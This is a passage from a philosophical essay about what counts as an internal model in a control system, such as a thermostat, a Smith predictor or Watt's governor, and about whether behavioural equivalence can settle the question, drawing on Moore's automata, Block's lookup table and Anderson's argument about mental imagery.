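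Kennaway replied that sharing information with a thing differs from modelling it, and that both ideas are useful and already have good names. His point about the thermometer applies here too, since a thermometer shares as much information with the room as a thermostat does. In a later discussion he added that a keycard is not a model of the doors it opens. He also looked through several textbooks on model-based control and found that their models resembled the controlled process in structure. Some were subsystems engineers had designed to give the same outputs as the process for the same inputs.

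SilasBarta answered that a computer model of an aircraft is only hardware with its switches set a certain way, and makes no prediction until a person reads it. Requiring models to make predictions would therefore exclude it, and requiring them to correspond perfectly to their targets would exclude almost every model. These are fair points against Kennaway's wording, but they don't rule out the footprint, which shares plenty of information with the shoe. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so if sharing it is enough, the room has as good a model of the thermostat as the thermostat has of the room. SilasBarta's wording excludes the footprint and the room only because it is limited to controllers, a restriction that has nothing to do with information.

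A perfect thermostat, one that always held its room at exactly 20 degrees, would share no information with the room's temperature, because a constant temperature leaves no uncertainty for its sensor to reduce. It might still share a lot of information with the weather.

SilasBarta's definition is about compression, but it doesn't quite support premise 2. Its observer uses the system to shorten a description of the *environment*, whereas the observer in the argument from prediction looks for a short description of the *system's behaviour*. The rule o = 4(20 − p) briefly describes the proportional controller's outputs whether or not its readings are related to the room. To find out whether they are, an observer needs a separate record of the room.

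### Information that a system needs in order to survive

One way to repair the definition is to count only the information that matters to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. They were trying to define meaning, not models, but intended their test for any physical system.

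The test breaks the statistical link between a system and its environment and changes nothing else. Let p(x, y) be the probability that the system starts in state x and the environment in state y. Scrambling replaces this with p(x)p(y), so each state of the system and of the environment is as probable as before, but the system's state gives no information about the environment's. The scientist then works out how the original and scrambled versions develop and compares the system's viability after some period, meaning how well it has kept itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by how narrow a range of states the system stays in, since a system whose parts could be in almost any arrangement has probably fallen apart.

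Moving rocks at random between fields makes almost no difference to how many have crumbled after a year. Hurricanes would also hold together about as well over an hour if they swapped places with other hurricanes over equally warm seas. But a bird that has hidden food cannot find its stores if it is moved to a random forest, so it is more likely to die within the year. Information about the environment can even do harm, as it would for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

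To find out how much of the information matters, the scientist scrambles it in stages and finds the smallest amount that leaves viability unchanged. Suppose a system starts with one bit about which of two places has food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its viability. Only the bit about food is semantic.

This excludes the footprint and the thermometer, since neither falls apart when someone scrambles its relation to its surroundings. Unfortunately, it seems to exclude the thermostat and the Smith predictor as well. With scrambled readings, the room gets too hot or too cold, but the thermostat stays intact. The result changes if the scientist treats the whole heated house as the system and counts it as viable only while its pipes are unfrozen. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability measure, the period and the boundary of the system. They defend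 survival as a standard because almost any other goal requires it. That makes sense for birds, but a thermostat's purpose is to keep a room warm rather than to survive.

The scrambling idea is still useful if an experimenter measures how close the room stays to 20 degrees instead of measuring survival. By that measure, the thermostat would pass and the thermometer would fail. An on-off thermostat whose metal strip shares 3 bits with the room might need only the one bit that determines whether the heating should be on.

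### Structural correspondence and the Smith predictor

Kennaway's definition requires a model's signals to carry information about properties outside it and to relate to one another as those properties do. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed a similar idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), suggesting that thinking relies on small-scale models of the world. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but works like the tides in the relevant respects. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* (Williams, 2018) builds a theory of mental representation on Craik's work. Williams rejects the view, which he says is widespread in neuroscience, that a brain state represents whatever it reliably varies with.

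For a process that changes over time, the requirement can be stated using a rule f that pairs each inner state with an outside state. If the inner state x is followed by x′, then f(x) should be followed by f(x′). Moving the model forward one step and then looking up the matching outside state should give the same answer as looking up the present outside state and waiting for the next one.

The Smith predictor, which the engineer Otto Smith introduced in 1957 for processes with long delays, meets this requirement. Suppose water in a shower takes 20 seconds to travel from the mixing tap to the shower head. Every five seconds, an ordinary controller measures the temperature at the head and raises the tap's setting by half of any shortfall. The water starts at 30 degrees and the target is 38. Nothing changes at the head for the first 20 seconds, so the controller raises the setting by four degrees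 four times, to 46. The water at the head then climbs to 48 degrees, falls to 26 and climbs again to about 52, with the swings still growing.

A Smith predictor adds a simulation of the pipe. In this case it can be a row of the last four tap settings, which move along one place every five seconds as the water moves along the pipe. The newest entry is the temperature of the water that has just entered the pipe, and the oldest is the predicted temperature of the water now reaching the head. In place of the raw measurement, the controller uses

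estimate = newest entry + (measured temperature − oldest entry)

The part in brackets is the error in the simulation's prediction, which is zero if the simulation is accurate. In that case, the controller compares the reference with the temperature of water already on its way. It moves the setting from 30 to 34, then to 36, 37 and 37.5, and the water at the head follows 20 seconds later without overshooting. Now suppose the water loses two degrees in the pipe and the simulation leaves this out. The measured temperature is then always two degrees below the predicted one, which lowers the estimate by two degrees. The controller therefore keeps raising the setting toward 40, and the water at the head approaches 38.

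Each entry in the row corresponds to a stretch of water, the order of the entries corresponds to the order of the water in the pipe, and moving the row along corresponds to the flow. An engineer could multiply out the arithmetic to get a single rule:

next setting = 19 + ½(newest entry) + ½(oldest entry) − ½(measured temperature)

This rule has no separate term for a simulation, but the controller still has to store each setting for 20 seconds before using it as the oldest entry. Someone who examined the controller could therefore find the correspondence even if the engineer had not labelled any part of it "model".

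The other cases are less clear. A higher column of mercury corresponds to a higher temperature, so even a thermometer has a little structure in common with its surroundings. The same is true of the thermostat's strip, as Kennaway conceded. He could say that four stored settings and a rule for moving them along make a much richer model, but that is a difference of degree. Alex Morgan argued in *Representations Gone Mental* (2014) that simple detectors and structural representations, properly understood, are not really distinct, and that even plants contain structural representations. The footprint has more structure in common with the shoe than the thermostat has with its surroundings, because the distances between many points on the footprint match distances on the shoe.

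Williams describes the similarity view as heretical for much of the twentieth century. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, one of its critics, pointed out that similarity works in both directions and representation doesn't. A portrait of a duke represents the duke, but the duke doesn't represent the portrait. Correspondences are also very easy to find. Four cups on a shelf correspond to Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Tunis if the leftmost cup goes with Oslo and "to the left of" goes with "north of". Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, even constructs a correspondence between a rock and the waves on its beach. Williams's theory addresses this by requiring a mental model to share structure with its target in a form that the mind can exploit for prediction.

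### Use by the system

Many philosophers count part of a system as an internal model only if the system uses it. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel describes three components of representation: the thing represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that uses the state to deal with the thing. He quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell's definition that X designates Y for a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y.

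This is a good reply to Kennaway's complaint that a thermometer passes the test as well as a thermostat does. In a thermostat, the switch responds to the bend of the strip, but nothing in a thermometer responds to the height of the mercury. A person who reads the thermometer is a user, but then the person and the thermometer together are the system that has the model. One participant in the 2009 discussion said, from a programmer's perspective, that a temperature indicator alone is not a model, but that its value becomes one as soon as something depends on it. The footprint fails for the same reason, even if a detective finds it useful.

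William Ramsey thinks this version of the criterion is too generous. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asked what a part has to do to serve as a representation rather than just another link in a chain of causes. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin strikes the cartridge and sets it off, but nobody thinks the pin represents the pulling of the trigger. The bimetallic strip looks like a similar case. Fred Dretske had argued that the strip does represent the temperature, because engineers put it in the thermostat for what its bend indicates. Ramsey replied that a part can be put in a device because it responds reliably to something and still be only a relay. He was more willing to count maps and models as representations, because their users rely on how the parts relate to one another. The shower controller's row of settings would meet that standard, but the strip would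 not.

Nicholas Shea takes a more liberal view in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He accepts both correlations and structural correspondences if they help explain how the system achieves outcomes that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilized. The cups on the shelf don't qualify, because their match with the cities has no effects. Thobani likewise thinks a controller or a person must be able to exploit the correspondence to succeed at some task. This implies that whether something is a model depends partly on who or what is using it.

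### The dispute about Watt's governor

James Watt's governor, which controls a steam engine's speed as a thermostat controls temperature, has become the standard test of these ideas. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

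Tim van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that Watt's centrifugal governor has no representations, and that cognition may be more like this governor than like a digital computer. He accepted that a representation stands in for something and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it. But he thought it tempting but misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. He argued that if it did, describing it that way should help to explain how the governor works, and he observed that representations never appear in the standard explanations.

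Bechtel answered that it doesn't matter whether an explanation uses the word "representation". Van Gelder himself explained that the arms rise as the speed increases and thereby close the valve. To Bechtel, this amounts to saying that the angle of the arms stands in for the speed and that the valve uses that angle. He added that the flywheel, the arms and the valve work on different engineering principles. Steam pressure and the load determine the engine's speed, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. He thought nobody can understand why the arrangement works without seeing the angle as a stand-in for the speed.

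He is surely right about the word. The claim about understanding is less convincing, because we can trace the causes from the flywheel to the arms, to the valve and back to the flywheel without saying that any part stands for something. Ramsey could describe the firing pin in the same way.

Van Gelder also argued that "standing for" is too simple a relation to capture what happens between the arms and the engine. The angle θ of the arms obeys the equation

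d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − b·dθ/dt

where ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity and b measures friction at the hinges. When the arms have settled, the acceleration and the friction term are both zero, which leaves cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, a spindle turning at 5 radians per second holds them about 38 degrees from the vertical, and one turning at 6 radians per second holds them at about 57. But if the speed rises suddenly from 5 to 6, the arms take time to catch up, and for a while their angle doesn't match the speed. Meanwhile they are already closing the valve and changing the speed that they are supposed to represent.

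This proves that the angle still records the speed, but with a delay. A medical thermometer also takes time to settle, and it slightly cools the patient's mouth, yet it still records temperature. An equation can also describe the governor well without ruling out other descriptions of it.

The remaining disagreement is about standards. Bechtel counts a state as a representation if another part of the system acts on the information it carries. Van Gelder wanted calling a state a representation to explain something that the causal account leaves out. They agreed about how the governor is built and what it would do. The suspicion behind premise 2, that such disputes are empty, therefore seems more justified here than for the Smith predictor, where calling something a model leads an engineer to expect a particular kind of part.

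### The possibility of being wrong

Philosophers often require that a representation be capable of being wrong, as a map is when it shows a bridge that isn't there. Mutual information doesn't measure whether a signal is right or wrong. Suppose someone installs the crude warm-or-cold sensor backwards, so that it always shows "cold" in a warm room and "warm" in a cold one. A heater wired to it would come on when the room is warm and stay off when it is cold. The sensor still shares exactly 1 bit with the room, because anyone who knows about the mistake can tell from the reading whether the room is warm or cold.

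We can call the backwards sensor *wrong* only if we have a standard for what it should show. Bechtel explains that most theorists find this standard in the state's function, meaning what evolution or people selected it to do. Ruth Millikan takes this idea the furthest. Bechtel illustrates her view with an instrument that engineers design to detect radiation leaks, in a place where no leak ever happens. All its alarms are false, so they share no information with leaks. On Millikan's view they still represent leaks, so mutual information is not even necessary for representation.

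A thermometer can be wrong by this standard because its makers meant it to show the temperature. If a burglar wears somebody else's shoes, the detective draws a false conclusion from the footprint, but the footprint itself isn't wrong. The thermostat with a candle beside it is harder to judge. Its sensor is five degrees warmer than the rest of the room, so the reading is correct if it stands for the temperature of the sensor, but five degrees too high if it stands for the temperature of the room. Biologists face the same choice with cells in the frog's retina that fire when a small dark shape moves past. Bechtel says that researchers call them bug detectors, rather than detectors of small moving blobs, partly because the frog responds in a way that would be appropriate for catching bugs.

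Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject functions that depend on a system's history because they want a theory that applies to things that never underwent natural selection and relies only on how a system now behaves in its environment. Kennaway had a similar reason for ignoring the designer. If an exact copy of a factory-made thermostat came together by accident in a scrapyard, the historical view would imply that only the factory-made one can misrepresent the temperature, though neither watching the two devices nor opening them would reveal the difference. For someone who hopes to judge by behaviour whether a system has an internal model, a historical definition is therefore worse than one that requires looking inside.

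Paweł Gładziejewski has proposed a condition that avoids this problem: the *system* should be able to detect its own errors. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, although it responds to an error, r − p. That error is the difference between the temperature someone wants and the temperature the sensor measures, and a cold room is not a mistake in the reading. The Smith predictor's bracketed term is the right kind of error, because it compares a prediction with a measurement. The term doesn't distinguish errors in the simulation from errors in the sensor, but the controller does correct for the mismatch.

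### Offline running

The most demanding of these criteria is that a system can use its model while receiving no input from the thing modelled. Rick Grush made this central to his account of representation in the 1990s. He suggested that the brain contains emulators, circuits that take a copy of a command to the muscles and produce the sensations that the movement would cause. With the muscles inactive, the same circuits could produce an imagined movement. Gładziejewski calls this property detachability and requires it along with structural similarity, guidance of action and error detection.

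Lack of current input is not enough to make something an internal model. A footprint gets nothing from the shoe once the walker has gone, but it doesn't use anything. The thermostat uses its reading but has no substitute for it when the reading stops. If its sensor sticks at 19 degrees, a proportional controller with a reference of 20 will run the heating at a constant level forever, whatever happens in the room. The shower's Smith predictor can keep working for a while if the sensor at the head fails and the controller keeps the last value of the bracketed term. The row of settings continues to move along, and its oldest entry, adjusted by that value, still gives the right temperature at the head. This lasts until something changes that the simulation leaves out, such as the heat loss from the pipe.

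Grush's imagined movements go further than this because they involve trying out an action without performing it. An ordinary Smith predictor never does this, since every setting sent to its simulation is also sent to the tap. Some model-based controllers do, by simulating several possible sequences of actions and then choosing one. Thobani notes that many researchers who believe in internal models have in mind this ability to explore an action's consequences without committing to it.

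Requiring complete independence from the world would exclude too much, however, since a walker who checks a map against every landmark is still using a map. Thobani calls full independence a fairly strong requirement and thinks that weaker degrees of it might be enough. Enactivists, who explain cognition as a continuing interaction between an organism and its surroundings, disagree more fundamentally. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2020) hold that the model exists in the controller's dynamics, including its actions, which is hard to reconcile with a model that runs while the actions stop. Thobani replies that a notion of "model" this broad may apply to too many things to be of much use.

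### Which definitions behaviour can check

An observer who can see only a system's behaviour and surroundings can still find a minimum for the mutual information between its inner state and its environment. If the environment affects the output only through the inner state, the output cannot carry more information about the environment than that state does. So if the output carries one bit about the environment, the inner state carries at least one. The inner state may also carry more than the output. For example, an on-off thermostat's output may carry one bit about the room while the bend of its metal strip carries three.

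Experimenters can also test whether a system's survival depends on its information by moving it to strange surroundings, although counting the bits that a bird has stored would require access to its brain. They can test for offline running by blocking the system's input and checking whether its actions still suit the situation. Success is good evidence, but a heating timer set by someone who had read the forecast would also succeed. A system that fails might still have a model that it didn't use.

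Structural correspondence and use are claims about a system's parts. One can test whether a thermostat uses the bend of its strip by pushing the strip with a pencil while the temperature stays the same and seeing whether the heating comes on. Many writers combine several of these criteria, but the table treats each one separately.

| Criterion | Footprint | Thermometer | Thermostat | Smith predictor | Can behaviour alone settle it? |
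|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares information with its environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can confirm this but not rule it out |
| Needs the information to survive | No | No | No | No | Yes, if experimenters may change the surroundings |
| Corresponds in structure | Yes | In one variable | In one variable | Yes | No |
| Uses the part that corresponds | No | No | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Can be wrong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, and if function depends on history, nor can looking inside |
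| Can detect its own errors | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can run offline | No | No | No | Yes, for a while | It can give evidence either way but not proof |

A defender of premise 2 could propose that "internal model" should mean only what behaviour can reveal. That would change the meaning of a term that engineers already use successfully for a particular kind of part. When they say that a Smith predictor contains a model, they are predicting what someone will find inside the controller.

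## Systems that behave alike but differ inside

Premise 3 of the argument from prediction restricts the relevant observations to behaviour. If behaviour settles whether a system has an internal model, then two systems that behave the same way must both have one or both lack one. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. This definition is the most favourable one for premise 3, because no observer of behaviour could have more data.

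### Two boxes on a toy train

Suppose a toy train runs round a circular track with four stations, numbered 0 to 3. Once a second it receives either a "go" signal, which moves it to the next station (from 3 it returns to 0), or a "wait" signal, which leaves it where it is. A sealed box on the train receives the same signals and lights a lamp whenever the train is at an odd-numbered station.

The box has two possible designs. The peg box contains a peg in a slide with four notches, numbered 0 to 3. Each "go" moves the peg along one notch, except that a "go" at notch 3 makes a spring pull it back to notch 0. The lamp is on at notches 1 and 3. The toggle box contains a switch that flips at each "go", and the lamp is on when the switch is up.

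If the train starts at station 0 with the peg at notch 0 and the switch down, the two lamps will always agree. Every "go" turns an odd station number into an even one or an even one into an odd one, and this includes the step from 3 to 0. So if the lamps agree before a signal, they agree after it. (With five stations they wouldn't, because the step from 4 to 0 goes from one even number to another.)

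The boxes differ inside. The peg's notch always matches the train's station, and the peg moves along the slide as the train moves along the track, so the peg box has the structural correspondence that Kennaway asked for in a model. If the train is equally likely to be at any station, the peg shares 2 bits of information with the train's position, while the switch in the toggle box shares only 1. Someone who opened the peg box could find out which station the train was at, but opening the toggle box would only narrow it down to two.

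Compression favours the toggle account in both cases. To describe the peg box, a theorist has to list which state follows each of its four states after each of the two signals. Naming one of four states takes 2 bits, so the list takes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 bits. Recording whether the lamp is on in each state takes 4 more, for a total of 20. The same description of the toggle box takes 2 × 2 × 1 + 2 = 6 bits. Both accounts predict the lamp perfectly, and the two-state account is 14 bits shorter, even when the box on the train contains a peg. In that case, it misdescribes the inside of the box, which has four positions.

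### What Moore proved about sealed machines

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out the general theory of what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. Both boxes are examples of his machines, which have a finite number of states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state.

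Moore called two states indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. To find such states, one sorts the states into groups by output, then splits a group whenever some input sends its members to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits. The peg box starts with the groups {0, 2} and {1, 3}. "Go" sends every member of one group to the other and "wait" leaves every state unchanged, so no group splits. Treating each group as a single state turns the peg box into the toggle box. Moore proved that, among machines that can get from any of their states to any other, exactly one smallest machine has a given behaviour, apart from the names of its states. An experimenter can discover that smallest machine, but many larger ones behave the same way.

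Behaviour can still reveal a good deal about a system's internal states. Suppose someone rewires the peg box so that the lamp comes on only at notch 0. The groups are now {0} and {1, 2, 3}. "Go" sends 3 to 0 but sends 1 and 2 elsewhere, so 3 splits off, and then 2 splits from 1 for the same reason. All four states are distinguishable, so any box that behaves like this needs at least four states, and someone who knew its state could always tell which station the train was at. An observer could establish this from the lamp without opening the box. As with mutual information, behaviour sets a minimum on what a system contains, and the peg box with its original lamp contains more than that minimum.

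Moore also found that experiments can destroy the information they are meant to reveal. One of his machines has four states, three of which give the same output. One input sends the first and second of these three to the same state, and the other input sends the first and third to the same state. For any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but the first input always erases one of the distinctions, so no single experiment can determine the starting state. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. An experimenter with several identical copies of the machine can avoid the problem by trying a different input on each, but that is rarely possible with people or animals.

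He also showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results but behaves differently in a longer experiment. For example, a box might work exactly like the toggle box for a million signals and then switch its lamp off for good. An experimenter can rule this out only by knowing a limit on the number of states. If the experimenter knows that one box has at most four states and the other at most two, trying all 32 sequences of five signals from the same starting states would reveal any difference between them. Anyone who claims to know a system's complete behaviour is therefore assuming something about its internal structure.

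Whether two systems behave alike also depends on which outputs count as behaviour. The computer scientist Robin Milner was interested in machines that accept the same sequences of inputs but leave different choices open along the way. Suppose two drinks machines each take a coin and then dispense tea or coffee. In one, both buttons work after the coin drops. The other internally selects a drink as the coin drops and locks the other button. Both machines can complete the same purchases, but a customer who wants tea will soon notice the difference. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) argues that an experimenter misses such differences only because the machines being compared are designed to hide them, showing only whether they accept a whole sequence. Similarly, a second lamp on the peg box's notch 3 would make the peg and toggle boxes easy to tell apart.

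### Block's machine and the reply from size

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down and stored every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each later reply, it finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line of that one. Block thought that this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", although its behaviour could match an intelligent person's for the whole hour. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

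The same method works for the train, using a table with a row for every possible sequence of signals and an entry for whether the lamp should be on afterward. But for 100 signals, each either "go" or "wait", the table would need 2^100 rows, or about 10^30, for the full-length sequences alone. At one bit per row, it would fill about a million 20-terabyte hard drives for every person alive. With 300 signals, it would need about 10^90 rows, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

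In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this growth to reply to Block. He proposed that sensible conversation is good evidence of intelligence if the machine manages it without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Any machine that fits in the universe meets this condition for a reasonably long test. Block had anticipated the complaint that his machine is too big to build. He was arguing against the concept of intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour, so his machine only had to be logically possible. That seems fair as an objection to a definition, but someone who wants to know what is inside an actual system can ignore machines that are too big to build.

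Drew McDermott, another computer scientist, questioned whether the table is as stupid as Block supposed. In a 2014 paper on the claim that a lookup table could pass the Turing test, he pointed out that somebody has to fill in the table. They could start with a program that models a human mind and automatically transform it, step by step, into a table with the same outputs. Anyone who credits the program with mental states would then need a reason to deny that the table has them. This resembles the argument that a thermostat contains its designer's knowledge, and Kennaway would probably answer it the same way.

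The reply from size does establish that a compact system that gives the right answers over a huge range of inputs cannot be storing them one by one. It must produce many answers with the same few parts, and this works only if the parts exploit some regularity in the task. But we can't tell from the system's size which regularity that is. The toggle box handles 100 signals with 1 bit of memory, and the peg box uses 2 bits. A third design might count every "go" from 0 to 100, which takes 7 bits, and light the lamp when the total is odd. All three are tiny compared with the table, but they exploit different facts about the task.

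The reply is also weak for simple devices. A proportional controller that distinguishes 200 temperatures could be a table of 200 rows, small enough to fit on a cheap chip.

### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people in the 1970s. Stephen Kosslyn and others thought that imagining an object involves something like a picture in the mind, while Zenon Pylyshyn thought the mind stores a structured description made of sentence-like propositions. In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John Anderson argued that behavioural data could not decide between the two views.

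In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object. When one figure was a rotated version of the other, people took about an extra second to answer for every 50 to 60 degrees of rotation. This looks like good evidence that they were turning a mental picture at a steady speed.

Anderson gave a recipe for constructing a rival theory. Let T be the process that turns a mental picture by a small angle, and let f be a rule that pairs each picture with its own description, such as a list of the coordinates of its corners. The rival theory stores descriptions and replaces T with

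T* = f T f⁻¹

Read from right to left, this means recovering the picture from the description, turning it, and describing the result. The rival theory treats the other processes in the same way, so its description matches the original theory's picture at every stage, and it predicts the same responses. If each step of T* takes as long as the matching step of T, the rival theory also predicts the same response times. For example, rotating a list of coordinates one degree at a time takes longer for larger angles, just as rotating a picture would.

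The rule f has to give different pictures different descriptions, so it doesn't merge states, as turning a peg box into a toggle box does. Anderson's argument therefore applies even when behaviour reveals every state. A box whose lamp comes on only at station 0 needs at least four states, but it could store them as notches in a slide or as a two-digit binary number. On Anderson's view, behaviour tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it, and a theorist can always compensate for a change in one by changing the other.

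Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn replied to Anderson in 1979. Hayes-Roth objected that a theory that has to convert every description into a picture and back will usually need more time or more machinery than the theory it imitates, and that Anderson had not shown that these differences would always cancel out. Pylyshyn thought that matching inputs and outputs was too low a standard. He wanted a theory to go through the same intermediate steps as the person and to explain many different tasks using one fixed set of basic operations. Anderson answered that T* need not literally perform the conversions, because some other mechanism might get the same result directly, and that nobody knew how fast the brain's basic operations were.

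Anderson seems to be right about any single task. But Pylyshyn's demand for fixed operations makes it harder for one theory to imitate another as the number of tasks grows. A theorist who assumes that a translation takes a tenth of a second when people rotate an image must assume the same when they scan or compare images. Anderson also allowed that simplicity and efficiency could favour one theory, and that physiological evidence might eventually settle the matter.

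### A proportional controller that matches a Bayesian one

In the 2009 thermostat discussion, Steve Rayhawk used behavioural equivalence to argue *for* attributing models to simple controllers. He considered problems in which the controlled system is linear, random disturbances follow bell curves, and the penalty for an error is proportional to its square. Baltieri and Buckley (2020) describe the usual solution, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. It combines a filter, which estimates the system's hidden state from noisy measurements, with a regulator that acts on the estimate. The filter uses Bayesian probability and depends on a model of the system, so a controller built this way has an internal model.

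A small example shows how such a controller can match one with no visible model. Suppose a device reads a room's temperature once an hour and then heats or cools the room by some amount. A random disturbance follows, with a variance of 1 (a standard deviation of one degree). The sensor's errors have a variance of 2. The aim is to minimize the average squared distance from 20 degrees, with no penalty for heating or cooling.

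The Bayesian controller stores an estimate of the temperature and a variance that measures its uncertainty. Just before a reading, the estimate is 20, because the last action was the one that should have brought the room to 20, and the variance is 2. Suppose the sensor now reads 21. The estimate and the reading are equally uncertain, so the controller averages them to get 20.5 and cools the room by half a degree. Averaging halves the variance to 1, the next disturbance adds 1, and the controller is back to an estimate of 20 with a variance of 2. Whatever the sensor reads, the result is

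change in temperature = ½(20 − reading)

This is the rule for a proportional controller. A device with no memory and no figure for its sensor's reliability could follow it and match the Bayesian controller's behavior forever.

Rayhawk argued that this sort of equivalence holds for the whole class of problems. If a Bayesian controller took over from the best linear one, it could work out all the beliefs it needed from the current reading, the reference and the linear controller's state, and more information about the past would not improve its performance. He concluded that the linear controller, together with the system it controls, already does all the information processing that affects the Bayesian controller's output. Andrew (1967) showed in *To model or not to model* that controllers that improve with experience may be mathematically equivalent whether or not they contain an explicit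 model. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) shows that, in linear models, a controller that infers the causes of its inputs adjusts to unknown outside influences by a mechanism equivalent to integral control.

Rayhawk also used the idea to explain when simple controllers do badly. If someone steadily turns up the earlier thermostat (k = 1, c = 4) by two degrees an hour, the temperature will lag half a degree behind the setting. He described such a controller as implicitly predicting that the reference will not change on average. He added that failing to adapt does not show that a controller lacks a model. A Bayesian controller that assigns zero probability to a change in the car's weight will ignore new passengers, as an ordinary cruise control does.

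But the rule alone doesn't determine which model to attribute. Suppose the sensor in the hourly example is perfect, but heating and cooling are expensive, so the device minimizes a penalty. Each hour's penalty is the squared distance from 20 degrees plus twice the square of the change the device makes. The best rule is again to make up half the gap, because closing it all at once would use too much energy and closing it more slowly would leave the room uncomfortable for too long. An observer could therefore attribute to the same device either a belief that its sensor is unreliable and no concern about energy, or complete trust in its sensor and a strong wish to save energy. Rayhawk stated the general point that finding a linear controller's implicit model of the system and its disturbances requires assumptions about the penalties and the reference, and finding its implicit penalties requires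 assumptions about the system and the disturbances.

This weakens the case that the model is in the controller, because observers who assume different costs will find different models. Rayhawk also concedes something to Kennaway with the phrase "together with the system it controls". In the hourly example, the Bayesian controller stores the expectation that the room is near 20 degrees, while the proportional device stores nothing and relies on the room actually being near 20. An equivalence works in both directions, so Kennaway could equally say that the Bayesian controller is a roundabout way to get a result that needs no model.

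The two controllers do differ in how an engineer can adjust them. Suppose she fits a better sensor, whose errors have a variance of 0.5. In a Bayesian controller that works out its own averages, she can change the stored variance from 2 to 0.5, and the controller will eventually close 73 per cent of the gap instead of half. The proportional device stores no such figure, so she has to calculate the new gain herself, using a model of the room in her head or on paper.

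### Widening the data

Defenders of the argument from prediction can best respond by collecting more kinds of data. In each of these cases, the competing accounts imply the same outputs but differ in what they imply about something else observable.

Timing is the easiest to add. Suppose the peg takes slightly longer to return from notch 3 to notch 0 than to move one notch along, so that every fourth "go" changes the lamp more slowly. A two-state account can include the fact that slow changes happen only when the lamp goes off, but it can't predict which of those changes will be slow. It therefore needs 1 extra bit each time the lamp goes off, or 500 bits over 1,000 "go" signals. The four-state account predicts every slow change and takes fewer than 20 extra bits to state, so compression now favours the correct account by a wide margin.

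Errors can be equally informative. In 1964 the psychologist R. Conrad showed people sequences of letters and asked them to recall each one. When they got a letter wrong, they tended to replace it with one that sounds similar, such as V for B. Unlike correct answers, these errors suggest that people had stored the letters as sounds, even though they had only seen them.

An experimenter can also cause errors deliberately by damaging the machine. If the spring in the peg box is stretched so that the peg returns only as far as notch 1, a long run of "go" signals will make the lamp repeat the pattern on, off, on. No two-state machine can do that, however faulty it is, because when the signal is always the same, it must either alternate between its states or get stuck in one. Finally, an experimenter can attach a probe to the slide and record the peg's position directly. For people and animals,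 the equivalent is a recording from inside the brain.

The comments on sbenthall's 2014 post about prediction include a medical version of this problem. ChristianKl pointed out that drug companies usually look for a molecule that acts on a particular protein in a particular pathway. A successful clinical trial shows that the drug helps patients, but it might be helping them through another pathway. Kennaway replied that the company would then have a wrong model that happened to make a right prediction, and that possibly getting lucky was a poor reason to think modelling the mechanism unnecessary. ChristianKl answered that over 90 per cent of drugs fail in trials, so every success involves luck, and that medicine might do better to spend money measuring drugs' effects than understanding pathways.

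They were partly arguing about different questions. A patient needs the trial to know whether the drug works, but finding out how it works requires further data, such as what happens when researchers give the drug with its intended pathway blocked.

Widening the data leaves premise 1 intact because the peg's position, like the result of cutting a thermostat's wire, is one more observation to predict and compress. But it means giving up premise 3. A defender might count timing and ordinary errors as behaviour in a broad sense, since an observer can record them from outside, but stretching a spring and attaching a probe involve the system's inner workings. Once these results count as data, the best *behavioural* model no longer determines what the system contains.

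Another commenter on the 2014 post, Dagon, suggested a compromise that would keep premise 3. He thought a person could use observations of a system's insides to model its inputs and outputs without copying its internal structure, and that this model might be smaller than the system itself. He called this "still black-box thinking", and it is sensible for many purposes. For the peg box, though, it gives the two-state account again, because someone who has seen the peg but wants to predict only the lamp can merge notches 1 and 3 and predict the lamp just as well. The four-state account is better only if the theory must also predict the peg's position.

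## Theorems that successful control requires a model

Moore's results show that behaviour can set a minimum on what a sealed system contains. Other theorists have tried to prove the more specific claim that any system that controls its surroundings well enough must contain a model of them. If they are right, an observer could measure how well a controller performs and conclude, without looking inside it, that it has an internal model.

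### The good regulator theorem

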